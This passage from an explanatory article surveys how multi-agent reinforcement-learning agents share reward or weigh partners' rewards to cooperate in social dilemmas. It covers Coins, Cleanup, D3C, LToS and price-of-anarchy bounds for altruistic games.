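# Agents that learn how much of their reward to share or how altruistic to be

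## Reward sharing and the free-rider problem

Reward sharing is a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a common environment. An agent that shares gives part of the reward it earns to other agents, so they benefit when it does well. Researchers use the method mainly to get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In early work, researchers set the size of the shares. More recent algorithms let agents adjust the shares during training, but their designers disagree about whether the adjustment should depend on the whole group's inefficiency, the agent's own return, or each partner's conduct. With any of these approaches, agents may meet free-riders, which benefit from others' cooperation but contribute nothing to it.

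### Learning agents and social dilemmas

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In the simplest training method, each agent treats the others as part of the environment and maximises only the reward it receives. An agent trained this way is called a selfish learner.

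A small public goods game shows why selfish agents learn not to contribute. Four players each hold 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution therefore gives every player 0.4 and leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off.

| Number of contributors | Payoff to a contributor | Payoff to a non-contributor | Total for the group |
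|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | – | 6.4 |

Each player ends with 1.6 if all four contribute and 1 if nobody does. Yet a player gains 0.6 by switching from contributing to keeping, however many of the others contribute.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The public goods game has only one, in which nobody contributes. Selfish learning tends to stop at a Nash equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that if all agents learn independently and settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one.

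Definitions of a social dilemma differ slightly. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define it as a game in which no policies that maximise the players' joint reward form an equilibrium. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set three conditions for games with any number of players. Mutual cooperation must yield more reward than mutual defection, and more than cooperating alone among defectors. Defection must also yield more than cooperation when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The public goods game has both fear and greed, since the gain from defecting is the same however many others cooperate. Their definition also includes games with fear alone, where players keep cooperating once everyone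 does.

The price of anarchy puts a number on the damage that selfish play does. It divides the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest total loss possible:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_{x^* \in X^*} \sum_i f_i(x^*)}{\min_{x} \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

Here $f_i$ is agent $i$'s loss, $x$ is the joint strategy of all the agents and $X^*$ is the set of Nash equilibria. A value of 1 means no inefficiency. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of four drivers choosing between two routes. When they divide evenly, each trip takes 65 minutes. A new link between the routes then creates a shortcut, which saves time for any driver who switches to it if the others don't. All four end up taking it, and each trip takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Computing the ratio exactly is intractable for games in general, because it requires finding both the best outcome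 and the worst equilibrium. The public goods game uses payoffs instead of losses, but its equilibrium is also inefficient, since the group gets 4 units when it could get 6.4.

### Coins and Cleanup

Most experiments on reward sharing use small video games, in which an agent must first discover, from many steps of movement, how to cooperate. In a payoff matrix, by contrast, "contribute" and "keep" are labelled moves. Two of the video games recur across experiments.

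Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a game in which two players, Red and Blue, move about a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, leaving the pair 1 worse off. When both players take every coin they can reach and the colours are random, half of the pickups add 1 to the joint score and half subtract 1, so the joint score averages zero. In another of their papers, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learned to take every coin, while prosocial agents, which counted their partner's reward as well as their own, took only coins of their own colour.

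The game's details vary from paper to paper. Gemp and colleagues use a 5 × 5 grid and episodes of 500 steps, and new coins appear at random with a probability of 0.005. For the same settings, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put the best joint return at about 50. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, keep exactly one coin on the grid and replace it as soon as a player takes it. Players who collect coins faster therefore see more of them in this version, so raw scores from the two versions are not comparable.

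Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup, a public goods game for a larger group, with five players in the original. Players earn 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and past a certain level none grow. Each episode begins just past that level, so nobody can eat until somebody leaves the field to clean the river. The cleaner gives up eating time, but anyone can eat the apples that then grow.

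To check that the game is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They then plotted what an agent would earn by cleaning or by free-riding, for each possible number of other cleaners. The resulting curves met their conditions for a social dilemma. The original game also lets players fine one another with a beam. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a fine takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the sender. Kong and colleagues remove the beams, put four agents on an 8 × 8 map and make an agent walk onto the waste to remove it. Without the beams, agents cannot punish free-riders directly, so reward sharing has to discourage free-riding instead.

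In Coins, Red can take Blue's coins or leave them, and Blue is the only other agent affected. In Cleanup, a clean river helps every agent at once. This benefit is non-excludable, meaning that an agent cannot give it to some partners and withhold it from others. A cleaner that wants to stop helping a free-rider has to stop cleaning, and the other cleaners then get fewer apples too.

### Caring weights and sharing weights

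Work on these games uses the word "altruism" for two arrangements that put the decision in different hands.

A caring weight is the weight that an agent puts on a co-player's reward in its own objective, with no reward changing hands. For two agents Peysakhovich and Lerer define the objective of agent $i$ as

$$U_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two rewards and $\alpha_i$ is agent $i$'s caring weight. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. Suppose agent 1 earns 10, agent 2 earns 4, and agent 1 has a caring weight of 0.3. Agent 1 then trains on 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. It still holds 10, and agent 2 still holds 4 and has gained nothing except a partner that may treat it better.

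A sharing weight is the fraction of its own reward that an agent passes to a given co-player. Let $w_{ij}$ be the fraction of agent $i$'s reward that goes to $j$, and $w_{ii}$ the fraction that $i$ keeps. After all the transfers agent $i$ has

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,r_j$$

and it trains on this sum instead of on $r_i$. Kong and colleagues use this rule for rewards, and Gemp and colleagues use the same rule for losses. The table of all sharing weights is the mixing matrix. Agent $i$ sets row $i$, and the row sums to one, so whatever leaves one agent arrives at another. Sharing of this kind is budget-balanced: it moves reward between agents without creating or destroying any. The columns need not sum to one. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, one of three agents trains on 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of the second agent's and 0.5 of the third's, simply because the other two chose to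 pass it that much.

Take the same two agents again, and let agent 1 pass 0.3 of its reward to agent 2, which passes nothing back. The mixing matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Agent 1 ends with 7, agent 2 ends with 4 + 3 = 7, and the total is still 14. The transfer also gives agent 2 a reason to help agent 1, because agent 2 now trains on $r_2 + 0.3\,r_1$ and gains whenever agent 1 does well. Agent 1 trains on $0.7\,r_1$, which is its old objective scaled down, so sharing gives it no reason to help agent 2.

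In Coins, when Blue takes a red coin, Blue gains 1 and Red loses 2. If Blue has caring weight $\alpha$, taking the coin is worth $(1-\alpha) \times 1 - \alpha \times 2 = 1 - 3\alpha$ to it, so Blue leaves the coin alone once $\alpha$ exceeds one third. If Blue instead has no caring weight and shares nothing, but Red shares a fraction $w$ of its reward with Blue, then Blue also receives a fraction $w$ of Red's loss. Taking the coin is then worth $1 - 2w$ to Blue, so Blue leaves it alone once $w$ exceeds one half. Sharing gives Red no new reason to spare the blue coins, since Red still keeps $1 - w$ from each one it takes.

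If both players share the same fraction $w$, each trains on $(1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j$, just as it would with a caring weight of $w$. Papers that use a single weight for a whole group can therefore use the terms "sharing" and "caring" interchangeably. The two schemes differ only when weights vary between agents or between partners, which happens once agents learn them.

Prosocial preferences and reward sharing have different weaknesses. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, since nothing obliges the partner to change its behaviour in return. A prosocial agent also has to know its co-players' rewards, which Kong and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. Reward sharing changes the partner's incentives, so it works only if the partner responds to them. For example, a program that always grabs every coin will keep doing so even when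 it receives a share of another agent's reward.

In the public goods game, equal sharing by all four players removes the dilemma. Every player keeps a quarter of its payoff and passes a quarter to each of the other three, so every player trains on the group's average payoff. A contribution costs 1 and produces 1.6, which raises the group's total by 0.6 and each player's objective by 0.15. (Slightly smaller shares would also work in this game.) Each player now does better by contributing, whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone contributes and gets 1.6. If only one player shares, giving away three quarters of its payoff, it still loses 0.15 by contributing, instead of 0.6, because the others don't share their gains with it.

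### Weights set by hand

For several years researchers chose these weights themselves. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied stag hunts, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In their basic version, both players get 2 if both hunt, a forager always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, but selfish learners often drift to foraging because the partner may not hunt.

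If hunting alone gives a reward of −2, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks the chance of its partner hunting is at least 3/4. A caring weight of 0.5 lowers this threshold to 3/8, because the player now also considers the loss to its partner if it forages while the partner hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts, raising either player's caring weight enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of the two-player matrix game, one agent with a weight of 0.5 did almost as well as two. The effect weakened in larger groups. In a five-player game where the lowest effort determines what everyone gets from a project, even five prosocial agents coordinated badly. Stag hunts also have no free-rider problem, since nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts. Success in them is therefore weak evidence about the public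 goods game, where withholding a contribution always raises a player's own reward.

Hughes and colleagues used a different preference, taken from behavioural economics. They penalised agents for earning less than others and for earning more, and fixed the strength of both penalties in advance. The penalty for earning more, a crude model of guilt, increased cleaning in Cleanup, but only when enough agents in the group had it.

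Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, gave McKee and colleagues a third formula. Each agent has a target angle for the ratio of the others' average reward to its own. At 0° it wants everything for itself, at 45° an equal division, and at 90° it wants the reward to go to the others. The agent trains on

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\rvert$$

where $\theta$ is the angle it observes and $w$, here, is the strength of the preference and not a sharing weight. No reward changes hands, so this belongs with caring weights, although the agent aims at a distribution and does not add up rewards. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play.

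In Cleanup, populations with every agent at 0° earned a mean collective return of −9.9, and populations at 45° earned 1.1, which is hardly better. Part of the reason may be that the angle ignores amounts, so a group whose members all earn equally little meets a 45° target as well as a rich group does. Populations at 90° earned 563.8, though most of the reward went to a few agents. The best result, 1,938.5, came from mixed populations with angles scattered around 75°, a setting McKee and colleagues had to find by trying many.

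The best-known case of hand-set sharing is OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes, in April 2019. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward of each hero was

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

where $\rho_i$ is what the hero earned itself, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is a number that OpenAI called "team spirit". In terms of sharing weights, each hero keeps $1 - 0.8\tau$ and passes $0.2\tau$ to each teammate. OpenAI raised $\tau$ by hand from 0.3 to 1.0 in the course of training, so that a hero that at first kept 76% of its reward ended with an equal fifth of everyone's. Full sharing was the goal from the start, because only the team's victory counts. But an agent that receives reward for whatever four teammates happen to do has trouble telling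 which of its own actions helped, and a low $\tau$ gave clearer signals while the heroes learned the basics of fighting. In a later training run OpenAI raised $\tau$ only to 0.8, and the system reached the same level of skill.

OpenAI could ignore free-riders because it trained all five heroes to win together, but an agent that plays with strangers has to deal with them. If its sharing weight is fixed at a quarter, it keeps giving a quarter of its reward to a co-player that never contributes. Lowering the weight for everyone also reduces what cooperators receive. However, sharing weights can be set separately for each partner. Even in Cleanup, where any agent can eat the apples, an agent can share reward with those who clean and give nothing to those who only eat. It would have to learn which partners contribute, and the question is whether it can then stop giving to free-riders without disrupting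 cooperation among the others.

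## Adjusting shares to reduce the group's losses

Gemp and colleagues' algorithm, D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), sets the shares to reduce the group's inefficiency. Each agent adjusts its own row of the mixing matrix to lower an estimate of the price of anarchy, which measures that inefficiency.

### Why agents might need different incentives

In some games the only equilibrium is bad for everyone. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's loss is

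$$f_1 = x_1^2 + \frac{1}{x_2^2 + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant, and player 2's loss has the same form with the roles reversed. Player 1 controls only the first term, so it chooses 0, and player 2 does the same. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, each of them then loses 10. If both chose about 0.95, each would lose only 1.9.

Equal sharing solves the problem in this game because each player then trains on the average of the two losses, which is lowest when both choose 0.95. Opponent-shaping algorithms, which let an agent anticipate how its behaviour will change what its partner learns, do not help, because player 2's best choice is 0 whatever player 1 does. The strongest argument for adjusting shares according to the group's inefficiency is that players in such a game do better only if their incentives change.

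A central authority could impose the change, but it would have to collect every agent's preferences, and do so again whenever they changed. The whole system would also depend on that authority. Gemp and colleagues therefore want each agent to set its own shares. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from economics rules out any mechanism that always achieves the best total outcome, balances its budget, attracts self-interested participants and leaves them in equilibrium. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget, and its designers aim to come close on the other three.

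D3C agents start almost selfish, keeping 99% of their own reward or loss, rather than sharing everything equally. They share more only when selfish learning goes badly, so they have no reason to change in a game where it works well.

### From the price of anarchy to a rule for each agent

With losses in place of rewards, agent $i$ trains on entry $i$ of

$$f^A = A^\top f$$

where $f$ lists the agents' original losses and $A$ is the mixing matrix. The transpose is there because agent $i$ sets row $i$ but trains on column $i$. The rows lie on the simplex, the set of non-negative shares that sum to one. Because this sharing is budget-balanced, a fall in the group's total loss during training means that the agents have changed their behaviour and not just their accounts. Non-negative shares also prevent an agent from training to harm another.

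Ideally, the agents would choose $A$ to minimise

$$\rho(f^A) - \nu \sum_i \log A_{ii}$$

where $\rho$ is the price of anarchy. The second term penalises agents for moving away from their original losses, and $\nu$ sets the size of the penalty. Since $\rho$ is usually intractable, Gemp and colleagues replace it with a local price of anarchy, which covers only the short line between the agents' current joint strategy and the one they will reach after the next gradient step. It divides the total loss at the worst equilibrium on that line by the lowest total loss on it.

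To bound this ratio they use the theory of smooth games, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden developed. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for any two joint strategies $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_i f_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) \le \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) + \mu \sum_i f_i(x')$$

with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. On the left, each player in turn switches to its part of $x$ while all the others stay at $x'$. Now let $x'$ be an equilibrium and $x$ the best possible outcome. Nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium alone, so the left side is at least as large as the total loss at $x'$. Rearranging shows that the total loss at equilibrium is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the lowest total. The price of anarchy therefore cannot exceed $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

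On a short enough line, each agent can estimate its own $\lambda$ and $\mu$ from quantities it measures before and after a gradient step. This gives each agent a number

$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t \,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A(x) + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\, f_i^A(x)}\right)$$

and, up to a small error, the local price of anarchy is no higher than the largest $\rho_i$ in the group. Here $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\bar\mu$ is a constant that the designer picks. The first term inside the brackets is the rate at which the agent's mixed loss grows, relative to its size. The second term becomes negligible when $\bar\mu$ is large. Without it, $\rho_i$ is the factor by which the agent's mixed loss rises over the step, or 1 if the loss falls. The proof requires positive losses, gradients that do not change too abruptly and a small step.

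Suppose that two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that their losses are $f_1 = x_1 - 2x_2$ and $f_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$. If both numbers are −1, each player loses 1. Each player can reduce its own loss by lowering its own number, so a gradient step of size 0.1 takes both numbers to −1.1. But each player's move raises the other's loss by twice as much as it lowers its own, so both losses rise to 1.1. The local price of anarchy is 1.1, which equals the bound. Gemp and colleagues use a general version of this game to show that the bound can be exact, though they do not expect it to be exact in most games. If each player instead passes 0.4 of its loss to the other, the same size of step from −1 raises both numbers slightly, and both losses fall to 0.98.

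The largest $\rho_i$ exceeds 1 by at most the sum of all the agents' excesses. Gemp and colleagues therefore let each agent reduce its $\rho_i$ by changing its own row of the matrix, without anyone solving for the whole matrix.

In practice, they drop the logarithm from the formula and replace the second term with a constant $\epsilon$, because the logarithm needs positive losses and rewards in video games can be positive or negative. They argue that this is justified because the ratio depends on an arbitrary baseline. For example, adding 100 minutes to every trip in the four-driver network would change the price of anarchy from 80/65 (1.23) to 180/165 (1.09) without affecting any driver's choice.

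Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its shares while its mixed loss is falling and changes them when the loss rises. Gemp and colleagues call this rule "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift", after Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a successful strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the game with $\kappa$, both losses rise as the players approach 0, so the players would start to change their shares.

The rule is derived from the total loss, but an agent that follows it tracks only its own mixed loss, which includes other agents' losses only to the extent that those agents pass them on. At the start, a D3C agent therefore responds almost entirely to its own results. The mixing still seems to matter, since a variant that used each agent's original loss worked in a prisoner's dilemma with two players but failed with three, five and ten.

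### The version for reinforcement learning

To calculate the exact gradient for its shares, an agent would have to differentiate through the other agents' losses. This is possible in a small mathematical game but rarely in a video game, so the reinforcement-learning version of D3C works by trial and error:

1. The agent shifts its shares slightly in a random direction.
2. It holds the new shares for a random number of training steps (between 5 and 10 in Coins and Cleanup). During this time all the agents broadcast their rewards, and each trains on its own mixture.
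3. It compares its mean return with the mean return from the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its shares in the opposite direction to the shift, and a larger fall causes a larger move. If the return rose, it leaves the shares where they were.

The agents need to exchange only their rewards and shares, not their policies. However, step 4 describes the rule with $\epsilon$ at 0, and Gemp and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 100 for Coins and Cleanup. The size of each move depends on

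$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{now}}}{\tau} + \epsilon\right)$$

where the two $G$s are mean returns and $\tau$ is the length of the trial. With $\epsilon$ at 100, an agent backs away from almost every shift it tries, even a successful one, but backs away less after a success. Because the shifts are random, the constant part of these moves cancels out over many trials, and what remains still favours shares that raise the return. Any single move contains a lot of noise.

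The penalty for moving away from an agent's original reward was zero or close to zero in the video games, so it did little or nothing to keep agents selfish. The algorithm also stops any share from falling to zero, so a D3C agent never completely stops sharing with a partner.

### Results when every agent uses D3C

In the simplest test, the four-driver network, drivers using ordinary gradient descent settled on the equilibrium with 80-minute trips after the shortcut opened, whereas D3C drivers came close to the best possible total travel time on average. Gemp and colleagues then generated 1,000 random networks in which a shortcut makes everyone slower (Braess's paradox). D3C drivers again had shorter trips on average than drivers who could not share.

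In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player sets a level of cooperation towards each of the other nine. A player does best when everyone cooperates with it, it defects against everyone, and the others defect against one another. Selfish learners defect completely, for a total loss of 90. The lowest possible total is 81, reached when every cooperation level is 0.1, because nine of the ten players prefer any given level to be 0. The price of anarchy, the ratio of these two totals, is therefore 10/9. D3C reliably brought it down to 1 in 1,000 runs, but there was little room for improvement. A two-player version had more room, with a price of anarchy of 2, and D3C solved it too. Gemp and colleagues also describe a ten-player version with a price of anarchy of 10, but by their own loss function the ratio in that version is still 10/9.

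In the game Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table with six squares. The prey are the learning agents, and a program moves the predator towards the nearer one. A prey loses 1 whenever the predator ends up next to it and 0.01 whenever it tries to move. The prey under attack can escape only if the other moves out of its way at the same time, and a selfish prey has no reason to lose 0.01 to help. With D3C, the prey came to give more weight to each other's reward than to their own. In results from 1,000 runs, their joint return approached the maximum.

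The agents in Coins and Cleanup used deep neural networks, and Gemp and colleagues trained each group ten times. In Coins, D3C pairs earned nearly as much as pairs that maximised their joint reward directly, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while. In Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish learners, both individually and as a group.

The Cleanup groups also divided the work differently. When all five agents maximised the group's total directly, three of them always ate apples while the other two cleaned the river and ate nothing. D3C agents took turns, and every agent ended with a positive return. No agent in a D3C group could free-ride for long if the others kept rotating, but these were groups in which everybody used the same algorithm. (Gemp and colleagues consider selfish players alongside D3C agents only in a proof about the prisoner's dilemma.)

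Gemp and colleagues also tested D3C in a simplified Cleanup, where apples grow back quickly and agents always face the same way. Earlier researchers had used this version to test LIO, an algorithm in which agents learn to pay one another for helpful behaviour. D3C did nearly as well as possible, but so did the selfish learners that Gemp and colleagues trained, so the game is a poor test of whether sharing helps.

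HarvestPatch was harder for D3C. Apples grow in patches, and a patch dies if the agents strip it, so the group has to spread its eating across the map. D3C improved on selfish learning there, but only slowly. This may be because D3C compares returns over short trials, while the loss from stripping a patch comes well after the reward for eating.

The rule can also get stuck. Gemp and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose between two options. One combination of choices gives a total loss of −1, another gives −0.75, and the other two give 0. Even if the players share equally from the start, gradient descent from random starting points ends at −0.75 instead of −1 in three sevenths of cases. The players stay there because small changes would increase their losses. Since their losses are no longer rising, D3C gives them no reason to change their shares. The players already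 have the same objective, so different shares would not solve this coordination problem.

In another example, the lowest total loss would require player 1 to accept an unlimited loss so that player 2 could gain slightly more. D3C stopped at losses of 1.079 for player 1 and −1.162 for player 2, a total of −0.083, compared with 0 for each player at the selfish equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues present this as a sign that D3C avoids extreme inequality, and many people would prefer its outcome to an unlimited sacrifice. But D3C is meant to reduce the total loss, and here it stopped well short of the lowest total.

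### Who can refuse a share

An agent that passes on a share of its reward makes its partner better off, but one that passes on a share of a positive loss makes its partner worse off, which Gemp and colleagues compare to stealing. In return, the partner receives a training signal that shows how its behaviour affects the agent. They see this as the beginnings of a market where agents trade immediate reward for information, although the partner cannot refuse the trade.

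If agents share losses, a cooperator can make a free-rider bear part of the loss that free-riding causes, whereas sharing positive rewards, as in Cleanup, gives the free-rider part of the cooperator's reward.

Gemp and colleagues also tried the reverse, letting each agent decide which of its partners' losses to take on. This is closer to a caring weight, since the agent that causes the harm decides how much of it to count. The reversed version made little progress on the prisoner's dilemma, and they abandoned it. Taking on a partner's loss immediately makes an agent worse off, so D3C's rule will favour the change only if the extra information soon reduces the agent's loss by more than the amount it took on.

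They also prove that, under two narrow conditions, gradient descent with any fixed mixing matrix leads to the same Nash equilibrium of the game with mixed losses from any start. Agents must be free to choose any number as their strategy, and each agent's own choice must affect the curvature of every loss more strongly than all the interactions with other agents' choices combined. The losses in the ten-player prisoner's dilemma meet the curvature condition, but there's no reason to expect a video game with neural-network policies to meet it.

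Even where the proof applies, it covers only the agents' strategies with the shares held fixed. An agent at the equilibrium cannot gain by acting differently, but it might still gain by changing its shares, for instance by keeping all its own reward while still receiving part of everyone else's. The claim that joining D3C is worthwhile rests on experiments. In the symmetric games, agents did better individually when they all learned to share than when they all stayed selfish. That comparison doesn't show how an agent would do if it alone kept everything.

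### Sharing among neighbours

D3C agents never see the group's total, but *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes it in the objective that determines the shares. The paper's algorithm, LToS, is for networks such as a city's traffic lights, where each agent mainly affects its neighbours.

Every LToS agent has two policies. A high-level policy observes the agent's surroundings and decides how to divide its reward between itself and its neighbours. A low-level policy sees the same surroundings, and also the shares that the neighbours are passing to it, and chooses actions to maximise the agent's mixed reward. Together they solve

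$$\max_{\phi}\; J_\phi\big(\pi^*(\phi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*(\phi) = \arg\lim_{\pi} J_\pi(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the high-level policies of all the agents and $J_\phi$ for the network's total return. $\pi^*(\phi)$ is the behaviour the low-level policies converge to when each is optimized for its own mixed reward. The high-level policies are thus trained to choose shares that lead self-interested agents to maximize the network's total return.

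Budget balance makes this possible without a central controller. Because mixing leaves the total reward unchanged, the agents' expected returns add up to the network's. Each agent works out how its expected return would change if a neighbour passed it slightly more, and sends this number to that neighbour. The neighbour combines the numbers it receives to update its high-level policy. Yi and colleagues show that these separate policies approximate a single policy for the whole network. To save computation, they leave out the effect of a change in shares on the neighbours' next learning step. Since the low-level policy takes the incoming shares as input, its actions can still respond to them.

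A D3C agent has one row of shares, which changes gradually over training. An LToS agent can pick new shares whenever its surroundings change.

Yi and colleagues tested LToS in three settings, with five training runs in each. The simplest was a prisoner's dilemma in a corridor. Two agents start near the middle, where there is a goal worth 1, and each has its own goal at the far end. If both go for the middle, they collide and only one scores, so each gets about 0.5 on average. If each walks to its own end, both get almost 1. Selfish learners went for the middle. LToS agents quickly learned to walk to the ends, after a phase in which one agent gave all its reward to the other, which removed the temptation for both to go for the middle. Agents with fixed shares of one half also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, so cooperation in this game requires sharing reward but not learning how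 much to share.

In Jungle, 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food on a 30 × 30 grid. Eating gives a reward of 1. Attacking another agent gives 2 and lowers the victim's reward by 4, the same ratio of gain to loss as taking a partner's coin in Coins. Each agent shares reward with its three nearest neighbours, who change as the agents move. In Traffic, each agent controls the lights at one junction, and its reward falls as the queues there get longer. Yi and colleagues used an artificial grid of 36 junctions and a network of 33 junctions in Shenzhen with one hour of real traffic.

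| Method | Jungle: average reward per step | Traffic, grid: red lights per vehicle per junction | Traffic, Shenzhen: red lights per vehicle per junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic selfish learners | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| LToS's low-level learner without sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

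Yi and colleagues searched for the best fixed share in each environment, but it did little better than no sharing in Jungle and slightly worse in Traffic. Most of LToS's improvement came from adapting the shares to the situation. During the two rush hours in Traffic, most agents kept less of their own reward, and they kept least in the heavier one. In Jungle, LToS continued to outperform both fixed sharing and no sharing as the population grew from 10 to 50 agents.

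The Jungle results also support using shares instead of training every agent on the group's total reward. QMIX, an established algorithm that maximises the total directly, scored only 0.04. Its agents learned not to attack one another, but they also mostly stopped eating. With 20 agents, it is hard to tell from the total alone which actions helped.

These results show how well learned shares can work when all the agents have the same goal. In LToS, the high-level policy that sets each agent's shares is designed to increase the network's total reward rather than the agent's own. This suits a city that owns all its traffic lights. A free-rider would not use such a policy, and Yi and colleagues did not include any free-riders.

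### When more altruism makes equilibria worse

D3C and LToS both assume that the right mixture of rewards will lead to better equilibria. Research on the price of anarchy gives some reason for doubt. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) gave each player the objective

$$C_i^\alpha = (1-\alpha_i)\,C_i + \alpha_i\,C$$

where $C_i$ is the player's own cost, $C$ is the total cost and $\alpha_i$ is the player's level of altruism, from 0 to 1. They then asked how bad an equilibrium could be in several classes of game. In a linear congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. In a cost-sharing game, the users of a resource split its fixed cost. Utility games are a broad class in which extra resources add less and less to the group's welfare. Machine-choice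 games are congestion games in which each player picks one machine from the same list.

| Class of game | Worst case, all selfish | Worst case, all with altruism $\alpha$ | Worst case, all fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | $(5+4\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$ | 3 |
| Cost-sharing among $n$ players | $n$ | $n/(1-\alpha)$ | no limit |
| Utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine choice | 4/3 | $4/(3+\alpha)$ | 1 |

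The formulas for congestion and machine choice come from *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010). Chen and colleagues restated them in their own notation, extended the congestion formula to broader kinds of equilibrium and derived the limits for the other two classes.

Altruism can make a group worse off, as a cost-sharing example shows. Four players share a facility that costs 8, so each pays 2. Another facility costs only 1, but nobody uses it. A selfish player would move there and save 1, but the group would then pay for both facilities, raising its total cost from 8 to 9. A player with $\alpha = 0.5$ counts its own saving and the group's extra cost equally, so it gains nothing by moving. The group would pay only 1 if all four moved together, but staying is now an equilibrium because altruism makes each player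 unwilling to move first and temporarily raise the others' costs.

The best equilibrium, by contrast, tends to improve as altruism rises. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games its total cost is at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the lowest possible total, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. More altruism can therefore make good equilibria better while making worse ones possible, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. The game in which D3C sticks at −0.75 has the same problem. Equal sharing guarantees a good result only if learning cannot stop at a worse point.

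The formulas apply directly when all agents keep the same share of their losses and pass the same share to every co-player. If each of $n$ agents keeps a share $k$ and passes $w$ to each co-player, agent $i$ trains on $k f_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} f_j$. This is Chen and colleagues' objective with $\alpha = w/k$, multiplied by a constant. For example, if four agents each keep 0.7 and pass 0.1 to each of the other three, $\alpha$ is 1/7 and their worst case in linear congestion games is 2.6. If they share everything equally, $\alpha$ is 1 and the worst case is 3.

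Learned shares are rarely so even. Chen and colleagues do allow altruism to differ between players. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is the highest level in the group and $\alpha_{\min}$ the lowest, their upper limit on the price of anarchy for linear congestion becomes

$$\frac{5 + 2(\alpha_{\max} + \alpha_{\min})}{2(1 + \alpha_{\min}) - \alpha_{\max}}$$

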